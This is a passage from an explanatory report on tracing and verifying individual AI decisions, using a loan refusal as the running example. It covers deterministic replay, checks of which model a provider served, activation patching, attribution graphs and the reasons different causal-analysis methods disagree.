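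Kernels with one fixed order are slower because they cannot use the fastest method for each batch. In He's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved one. Within weeks, the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving program, had a deterministic mode that was 34% slower on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A request that needs a repeatable answer can also slow down other requests in its batch. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for a batch of eleven ordinary requests, and 415 when one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer.

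Several groups have since found faster methods. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and make every batch the same size by processing each prompt alone and then filling empty slots with dummy tokens. This produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels, but it wastes most of its computation when few requests come in. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, recheck it in fixed-size blocks, and return to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of their requests never needed this step. Xin and colleagues hold constant only the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel. Their method takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM. By late 2026, speed is a much weaker reason for not making decisions repeatable than it was a year earlier.

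Adoption has been quick but partial. The Chinese company DeepSeek used batch-invariant kernels in both training and serving for its V4 model, and its report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the overhead as minimal. For attention, DeepSeek uses two kernels, one for full loads and one for the remainder, designed to add in the same order. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its batch-invariant mode as still in beta and off by default. Gond and colleagues observed in January 2026 that deterministic serving was used mostly for debugging and verification.

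The built-in modes do not always work either. Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored results from an earlier request with the same opening. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested all of these variations in *Vosti*, comparing the complete list of token scores bit by bit. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Llama-3.1-8B matched in every comparison. Gemma3-4B, which is not among the models vLLM lists as tested, matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batches with one of the two attention kernels they tried, and in none of 90 across chunk sizes. Qin and colleagues also built a serving program with a machine-checked proof that such variations leave the scores unchanged, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They note that a deterministic program can still repeat a wrong result.

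Even when a deterministic mode works, it guarantees bit-for-bit identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software, so a lender that wants to replay a refusal in three years has to keep the old software and access to the old hardware. The mode also has to have been on when the model made the decision. Turning it on afterwards makes new runs repeatable, but they may differ from the run that produced the refusal.

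If the original run was not set up to be exactly repeatable, the next best option is to feed the recorded prompt and answer back through the model as a single text. The model then computes its activations and probabilities at every position without choosing any tokens, so the text cannot differ from the record. The values will usually be very close to the originals, though not identical.

### Checking which model produced an output

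A replay is of little use if the archived model is not the one that ran, and a model's name is not enough to confirm that they match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, some of which reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being picked, so some English prompts got replies with Thai or Chinese characters.

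Their main method needs the text, the seed and a trusted copy of the model. The checker runs the text through the copy, adds the noise that the seed generates, and finds the token t̂ that the copy would have picked at each position. If the provider's token t* is different, the score for that position is the gap between their totals:

δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the token's noise and T is the temperature. A tiny gap points to rounding, while a large one suggests that the provider ran something else. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected models whose weights the provider had compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to save money.

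A loan decision in the mortgage audit's format is only a few tokens long, and a compressed model would usually produce the same tokens as the full one. Karvonen and colleagues stress that reliable detection comes from adding up evidence over many tokens. The method can therefore show that a lender's provider generally runs the stated model, but it can rarely show that the provider used that model for a particular applicant.

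Activations carry more information per token. If the provider stores a compressed fingerprint of them for each token, two tokens are enough to detect the 4-bit weights. But a fingerprint shows only that the text and the activations match, so someone could type "Deny" by hand, run it through the right model and store a valid fingerprint.

### When outsiders have no copy of the model

Both of these checks require the weights, which many companies keep secret. Several schemes try to work around this, most using a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in a file changes. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model, logs about one kilobyte of scores per token, and must prove to an auditor that randomly chosen answers came from that model. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers,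 and the customer can recompute selected blocks inside secure hardware.

Another approach is a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, which a customer can check without seeing the weights. Such proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) handles a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only 5 of the computation's 163 parts: the first, the last and three chosen at random. If exactly one of the 161 parts between the first and last is false, the chance of catching it is 3 in 161, just under 2%.

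All of these schemes need the provider's cooperation, and at most they certify which model ran. They don't give the applicant or a court a run to edit. If the seeds are missing, a checker can still measure how improbable the text is under a trusted copy of the model, but detecting some faults, such as compressed weights, then takes five to ten times as many samples.

If a model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before "Deny" and the provider releases only the last word, an outsider with the exact prompt, the seed and the weights still lacks most of the text from which the model computed that word. They would have to regenerate the reasoning, and a single different token could change the rest of it. Once a provider retires a model whose weights it never released, outsiders cannot submit the old prompt again. Any later test of that model's decisions depends on whether the provider kept the weights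 and is willing to run them.

A lender that recorded everything about a loan refusal, including the chip the model ran on, could replay the decision a thousand times and learn no more about its cause than from the first run, because nothing varied between runs. Exact replay makes an edit interpretable, since any difference that follows must come from that edit. Once the edited run departs from the original, however, deciding how the two should share random draws is a separate problem. Replay also does not show which of the many activations in a forward pass to change first.

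## Following one output through the network

Researchers trace a single forward pass in two main ways. In activation patching, they replace one activation with its value from another run and measure how the output changes, which tests one suspected link at a time. In an attribution graph, they map which internal features contributed to which others and to the output for one prompt. The links in the graph are hypotheses that researchers then have to test.

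### Swapping one activation

Suppose an investigator wants to know how a debt ratio of 45% led to the answer "Deny". They write a second prompt that differs only in giving a ratio of 25%, so that every token keeps its position. Then they:

1. run the original prompt and subtract the score for "Approve" from the score for "Deny";
2. run the altered prompt and store its activations;
3. run the original prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored value and let the later layers recompute;
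4. subtract the scores again and compare.

With invented numbers for two attention heads, A and B, the results might be:

| Run | "Deny" score minus "Approve" score | Probability of "Deny" |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt (45%) | 0.4 | 60% |
| Altered prompt (25%) | −1.6 | 17% |
| Original, with head A's activation from the altered run | −0.2 | 45% |
| Original, with head B's activation from the altered run | 0.1 | 52% |

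Patching head A lowers the difference by 0.6, or 30% of the 2.0 gap between the two prompts. If the software always takes the most probable token, this changes the refusal to an approval. Patching head B lowers the difference by 0.3, and "Deny" remains more probable. Both heads carried information about the debt ratio, but only head A passes the but-for test by itself.

The score difference is a better measure than the score for "Deny" alone, because some components make the model more likely to write one of the two permitted words without favoring either. These components raise both scores, so their effects largely cancel out in the difference.

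The altered prompt also limits what the test can find. An instruction to refuse heavily indebted applicants would appear in both prompts, so a component that processes only this instruction would have the same activation in both runs. Swapping that activation would change nothing, even if the refusal depended on the component.

### From single components to paths

Head A adds its result to the residual stream, where every later component can read it. To find out which of them passed the effect on, researchers patch a single connection, or edge. One later component receives head A's activation from the altered run, and all the others receive the original. Path patching does the same for a route through several components. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of an edge e as

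effect(e) = M(x | e = e_x′) − M(x),

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, e_x′ is what the edge carried in the altered run, and M is usually the score difference. If the edge from head A to a perceptron in layer 20 has an effect of −0.45, and the edge from head A straight to the output has an effect of −0.1, most of the head's influence went through that perceptron.

Researchers can separately patch an attention head's three inputs, which are called the query, key and value. The query from the current position and the key from an earlier position determine how much weight the head gives to the earlier position. The value determines what the head carries over from there. Patching the key of the token "45" tests whether the number affected where the head attended, and patching its value tests whether the number affected what the head carried over.

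Every patch needs another forward pass, which makes it costly to test all the edges in a large network. Attribution patching estimates the effects from the two unpatched runs and a backward pass, which computes how quickly M would change with each number a component receives:

effect(e) ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

Here z and z* are the sending component's activations in the original and altered runs, and ∇M is the rate of change at the receiving component. Suppose head A's activation goes from (2, 1) to (1, 3) and ∇M is (0.3, −0.1). The estimate is (−1)(0.3) + (2)(−0.1) = −0.5, close to the −0.45 from the actual patch. The estimate assumes that the output responds linearly, which is often false, so an investigator should confirm important edges by patching them.

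Most patching studies look for a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a task across many prompts. A circuit explains the task in general, and averaging across prompts can hide what happened in one case. Many automatic methods also add up an edge's effects across all positions in the text, so an edge with an effect of +100 at one position and −100 at another appears to have no effect. Haklay and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small, an early open model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Allowing effects to cancel changed 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, while using a different sample of prompts changed 3.9%.

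The researchers also tested prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. In the altered prompts, the starting year was 1701. When they scored each position separately, they needed far fewer edges to reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. Anyone tracing a single decision can keep the positions separate, since there are no other prompts to align.

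### Features in place of neurons

Patching can show that a neuron mattered without showing what its activation represented. Neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many neurons. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a language model's multilayer perceptrons with units that are easier to interpret.

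These units are called features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the perceptron outputs at that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ.

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream, a^ℓ holds the features' activations, and ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's reconstruction of the perceptron's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and active features, so only a few of the many features are active at any moment. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

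Researchers label a feature by reading texts in which it is strongly active and checking which output tokens it promotes. The labels are often too coarse. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5". When they plotted it over all two-digit additions, they found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Testing every case is possible for this kind of arithmetic but not for features related to refusals.

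Replacing all the perceptrons with features produces a replacement model that can run by itself. The best one for an 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely token in 50% of tests. The tests included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher. But a replacement model that often gives a different answer cannot explain a particular decision without some correction.

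### Making the contributions add up

Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the real perceptron's output and the transcoder's reconstruction. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which are the weights that heads give to earlier positions, and the numbers used to rescale the residual stream. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

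Freezing the attention patterns makes the contributions linear. A head multiplies its weighted average by a fixed matrix, but the attention weights normally depend on the content too, so doubling a feature's activation could also change where the head attends. With fixed attention weights, doubling the activation doubles what the head carries over from that feature. The features already replace the perceptrons' non-linear steps, so the only non-linearity left is each feature's own threshold, and the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones.

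Each contribution is an edge in the graph. From source feature s to target feature t, it equals

A_(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t),

the source's activation times a weight. To get the weight, software takes the numbers that s writes to the stream, follows them along every route through the stream and the frozen attention heads, and measures how strongly t responds to what arrives. In full,

w_(s→t) = Σ_ℓ (W_dec,s^(ℓ_s→ℓ))ᵀ J_ℓ W_enc,t,

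where ℓ runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads, and J_ℓ is the combined effect of all routes from layer ℓ to t.

Suppose a feature for "Dallas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for "Texas", so the edge is 2.0. If other features contribute 0.6 and the corrections contribute 0.4, the input to "Texas" is 3.0, two thirds of which came from "Dallas".

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can label. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node ends there.

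A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune it, software takes the absolute value of every edge and scales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of these scaled edges, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The software then keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

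For one prompt, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors, counting pruned nodes as errors. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes reduced the score to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 reduced it to 0.58. A graph small enough to read is therefore not a complete causal chain, even at the level of features.

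### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised an association between the two cities. The researchers computed the attribution graph, labelled its features and grouped those with similar roles by hand. The simplified graph contained these links:

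- "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features.
- "Capital" features activated features that promote saying the name of a capital.
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin" features, which raised the score for "Austin".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" also raised that score directly.
- "Dallas" features raised it directly as well, without going through "Texas".

So the model found the state as an intermediate step and also used a shortcut. The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its accuracy in the real model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

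For a more specific test, the researchers gave the model the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The swap lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" then had a probability of 30.3%.

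To make the swap, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. According to Ameisen and colleagues, changes this large are often necessary, probably because the features capture only part of the real mechanism. But the network might never reach such values by itself, and Halpern's case of the poison and the antidote showed how an abnormal test situation can mislead. The swap is good evidence that the Texas features can determine which capital the model names, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed to "Austin" in the original run relative to the shortcut.

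Some of the other checks are also easier to pass than they seem. Researchers usually keep the attention patterns frozen during these tests, so suppressing one feature almost inevitably changes the next one as the graph predicts. A stronger test measures the effects further along. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn across 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graph's predictions. When they disturbed the real model and the corrected replacement in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers, so short links in a graph are more reliable than long chains.

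Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to one answer for almost every prompt they examined. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the sum while others work out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

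A cause can also begin well before the word it affects. Haiku completed a couplet by following a line that ended in "grab it" with one that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Steering the model towards a different final word worked only at the line break. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they studied. A model that writes reasoning before a loan decision might likewise have activations favouring "Deny" long before it writes the word, and someone who examined only the last position could miss where those activations began.

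### How much of the computation a graph covers

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, and they say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Influence that begins in error nodes cannot be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that a graph can trace all the way back to the prompt. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the score was 0.61 in the 18-layer model, so 39% of the influence on "telephone" began in error nodes. The completeness score, which also counts partly explained paths, was 0.80. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two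 smaller models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

Errors are worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write password-stealing software, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all of the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what in the request had caused the refusal. This is a serious weakness for investigations, which often begin because something unusual happened.

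Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be a cause. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, an investigator has to explain why the "can't answer" features were off, but a standard graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional Michael Batkin and looking at features active in either. Like activation patching, this requires the investigator to guess which comparison is right.

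The transcoder can also shorten the real chain. When the researchers asked which country goes with Copenhagen, a version with separate features for each layer showed a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read and avoids breaks in the chain, but it hides a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other layer by layer. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents the steps between the correct beginning and end.

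### Why attention went where it did

The most important gap comes from freezing the attention patterns. A graph shows what information an attention head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not why the model copied that word rather than another. Similarly, when Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list of options but left out the step of recognising the right year. For the loan refusal, a graph might show the 45% reaching the last position without showing why the head attended to the debt ratio rather than the income.

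Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. Before the softmax function turns them into weights, a head's attention scores have the form

score = x_qᵀ W x_k,

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the current and the earlier position and W is a fixed matrix. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

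score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors.

Here a_i and a_j are activations, and v_i and v_j are the directions the features add to the stream. A large positive term means feature i at the current position and feature j at the earlier one together drew the head's attention to the earlier position. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 such terms for a single pair of positions.

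An investigator also needs to know which attention heads carried a given edge. The number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues place features in the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then passes through no more than one layer of heads, but contributions through the perceptrons are no longer linear. The researchers had also tried replacing the attention layers with readable features, but this produced larger errors overall.

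For the Aunt Sally text, the researchers found that heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" partly because features for the name of an aunt or uncle were active at both positions. When they suppressed these features in the relevant heads, the model stopped copying and suggested common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to features marking 1945 as a correct answer, and moving these features to another option shifted the model's choice. The researchers couldn't fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

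In another case, the researchers asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They expected it to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question. The method showed instead that some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and others when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

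The Aunt Sally experiment had a problem similar to the one with the two stone-throwers. The researchers had to change between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop the copying. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head attends to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. This resembles Halpern's test, which holds "Billy hits" at its actual value to show that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. Testing heads one at a time without freezing the others could make it seem that none of them mattered.

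The method explains scores rather than the final attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word because its score for another was low. The relevant numbers are available for every position, but nobody has automated the search for the important ones.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, break down the space in which attention heads match queries with keys into a few readable parts. A head's score is high when features in the query and the key line up within one of these parts. Also in 2026, Anthropic introduced HeadVis, a tool for studying a head over many texts, in its online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A head can behave very differently on a broad range of text than on one narrow dataset, so a role that seems clear from a single prompt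 may be misleading.

Standard tools have been slower to change. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention and list this as a limitation of their software. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) does the same.

### Models, tools and labour

Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer is open software that computes, prunes and displays attribution graphs and runs intervention tests. It works on open models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open tools handled at most 2 billion. Anthropic also offers the method through the website Neuronpedia, where people can make graphs for their own prompts without writing code. The best-known traces are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024 whose size Anthropic has not published. It is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

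Each model needs its own transcoder. Hanna and colleagues list ready-made ones for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen-3 family up to 14 billion parameters. The list doesn't include Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B, both in the mortgage audit, so someone tracing one of those refusals might have to train a transcoder first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end GPU, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

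CLT-Forge makes this training available to outside researchers. Draye and colleagues used it to train a transcoder with about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The trained transcoder can be loaded directly into circuit-tracer.

Once a transcoder exists, most of the work is reading the graphs. In 2025, researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Longer prompts have more active features, which makes the graphs larger and slower to compute. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling and grouping features as highly manual. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a way to automate some of the grouping. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that also processes images,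 but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

An attribution graph normally covers the choice of a single token. That may be enough for a model that answers "Deny" straight away. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning first, each token comes from its own forward pass. At three hours per graph, tracing them all would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

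## Why sound methods can recover different causal chains

Two investigators could trace the same loan refusal in the same model, both using accepted methods correctly, and still report different causal chains. More time would not necessarily settle which was right. The disagreement can come from the way networks compute or from the question each method is used to answer.

### Components that cover for one another

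Many tests rely on ablation, which means removing a component by setting its activation to zero, its average or its value from another prompt. Ablating one component at a time fails when either of two components is enough to produce the output. Suppose heads A and B each send 3 units to a later component that adds its inputs but cannot output more than 3. Removing either head alone leaves that output at 3, so an investigator who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both reduces it to 0.

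Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warned that such gaps may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation will consistently miss those kinds. But Mueller also noted that researchers had not yet found exact overdetermination of this sort in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add together, so each component makes a measurable difference by itself.

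There is better evidence that networks compensate for a missing part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and could make it better at working without them.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a case in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write that name, which scores 2.57 higher than "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

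To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much more a head matters once the main heads are gone:

growth = effect of removing the head without the main three − effect of removing it with them in place

A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers first removed three different heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing as well as on how much damage their removal does.

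If the backups were idle in the original run, they don't belong in the causal chain, just as Billy doesn't, because his stone never hit the bottle. But an investigator still has to know about them to show that the main heads were causes. Gong and colleagues used their method to pick a set of heads, held those heads at their original values, removed the main three, and saw the margin fall sharply.

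Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that the backups are idle. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values on a scale λ, where 1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They found that the contribution of a later component r to the verdict is close to a straight line:

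E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal had weakened to some level, and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the change, and 52 of those had a negative γ, so they were already opposing the main neurons in the intact model. Removing the main signal ends this opposition, which can look like repair. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads behaved this way.

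The two accounts imply different causal chains for the same answer. In Gong and colleagues' account, the later heads did almost nothing in the original run, while in Ahmad and colleagues' account they were active and lowered the winning score, so a complete chain has to include them. The straight lines are good evidence against a switch in the components tested, but Ahmad and colleagues chose most of those components because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so other components may work differently.

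The formula also explains how two laboratories can disagree about one component. If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −2, the component contributes −1.5 in the original run, 0.5 when the main signal is neutral and 2.5 when it is reversed. Setting the main neurons to zero, to their average or to their value from another prompt gives the main signal different values, so the same component may appear to oppose the verdict or to support it.

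Removing components together helps with overdetermination and backups, but there are too many combinations to test. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 multilayer perceptrons, but these form 12,090 pairs and more than 10¹⁶ sets of eleven. Gong and colleagues avoid the full search only because someone had already identified the main heads. Mueller suggests building up sets one component at a time and running the test in reverse, by inserting an activation where it was absent. In the example with heads A and B, inserting either one alone would raise the output from 0 to 3, so the test would reveal both.

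### Links that do not form a chain

An investigator who establishes each link separately can still end up with a false chain. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, retells an example by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

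A loan agent could behave the same way. Suppose a high debt ratio makes the agent fetch the applicant's savings records, and it approves the loan because of what they show. The high ratio caused the search, and the search caused the approval, since the agent would have refused without it. But the high ratio didn't cause the approval, because with a low ratio the agent would have approved the loan without searching.

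Lewis defined causation as transitive, so that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. He did so partly to handle preemption, where a backup would have produced the same effect. In Hitchcock's example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, but it depends on the bullet in flight, which depends on the shot, so Lewis counts the shot as a cause. Hitchcock reaches the same verdict without assuming transitivity, by asking what would have happened if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still held back. Hall distinguishes two kinds of causation. Production is transitive, while dependence, which ablation and patching measure, is not.

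Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (2016) gives conditions under which dependence does carry through. Let a₁, b₁ and c₁ be the actual values of A, B and C, and a₂, b₂ and c₂ other possible values. In Mueller's summary, C depends on A if:

1. A = a₁ leads to B = b₁;
2. B = b₁ leads to C = c₁;
3. A = a₂ leads to B = b₂;
4. A = a₂ and B = b₂ together lead to C = c₂;
5. c₂ is different from c₁.

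The boulder case cannot meet both of the last two conditions, because without the boulder the hiker doesn't duck, and with neither the boulder nor the ducking he survives, as he actually did. Halpern gives a second set of conditions that is enough by itself: for each value B can take, some value of A produces it, and every causal path from A to C goes through B.

Mueller argues that neural networks will rarely meet either set of conditions. Many neurons jointly determine the value of B, so A alone seldom does. A can also affect C through too many routes that bypass B. With 1,000 neurons in each of three layers between A and C, a billion routes connect them. Every route must pass through the whole residual stream after a layer, but the stream is too large and mixed for anyone to interpret as one step. Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem by making contributions add up along each path,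 though they guarantee this only in the corrected replacement model.

Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small open model. Earlier researchers had studied how it continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their circuit contained a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing else in the circuit led into it. Their method kept only features that measurably changed the final answer, which excluded the ones that fed this feature.

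Mueller repeated the search, this time targeting the activation of the layer 3 feature, and found a chain. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the second detected lists of numbers in any order, and those in the third detected increasing lists. Mueller also found features for numbers inside citations, which were common in the sample of texts. These features probably explain little about how the model counts.

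An investigator who keeps only the components that affect the final answer therefore loses the explanation of how important intermediate steps arose, while one who keeps every local link gets a graph too large to read. Mueller recommends keeping some local links, reading each as a claim only about the two components it connects, and using varied texts to exclude features that matter for only a few inputs. The last suggestion suits general explanations better than single decisions, because a feature that matters for only a few applicants may have caused the refusal under investigation. For a single decision, it is more useful to change the first link in a proposed chain and check whether the last one changes.

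### Results that depend on the sample and the settings

Patching gives one exact score for each edge and pair of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed this score for every edge of GPT-2 small on many prompts from the name task. The standard deviation of an edge's scores was often about half their mean. With attribution patching, the faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

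Some of this variation is expected in traces of individual decisions, because an edge can matter more for one applicant than for another. The approximation also introduces errors.

Méloux and colleagues then measured how much of this variation carries over into circuits. They drew 100 random samples from the same set of prompts, allowing repeats, and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across three small models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits shared an average of 56% of their combined edges. The circuits also depended on the method's settings. When the task was to continue a prompt with a later year, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and another produced one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, yet each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

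The researchers also created altered prompts by adding random noise of different strengths, and the circuits changed with the strength. They recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit report how much it changes under resampling and other reasonable interventions.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much such choices change the conclusion an analyst would write down. The study again used GPT-2 small and the name task. It varied seven choices, including how components were removed, how success was measured and which prompts were sampled, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file with a regulator, that gave the part of the network that contributed most and how widely the contributions were spread.

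If p_c is the share of analyses that lead to statement c, the chance that two of them disagree is approximately

F = 1 − Σ p_c².

The disagreement rate, F, was 73.2%. The most common conclusion, reached in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is located in many components in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28.5%, was that it is located in a few components in the late layers. The most influential choice was the measure of success, but even when this was held constant, the disagreement rate was 59.4%.

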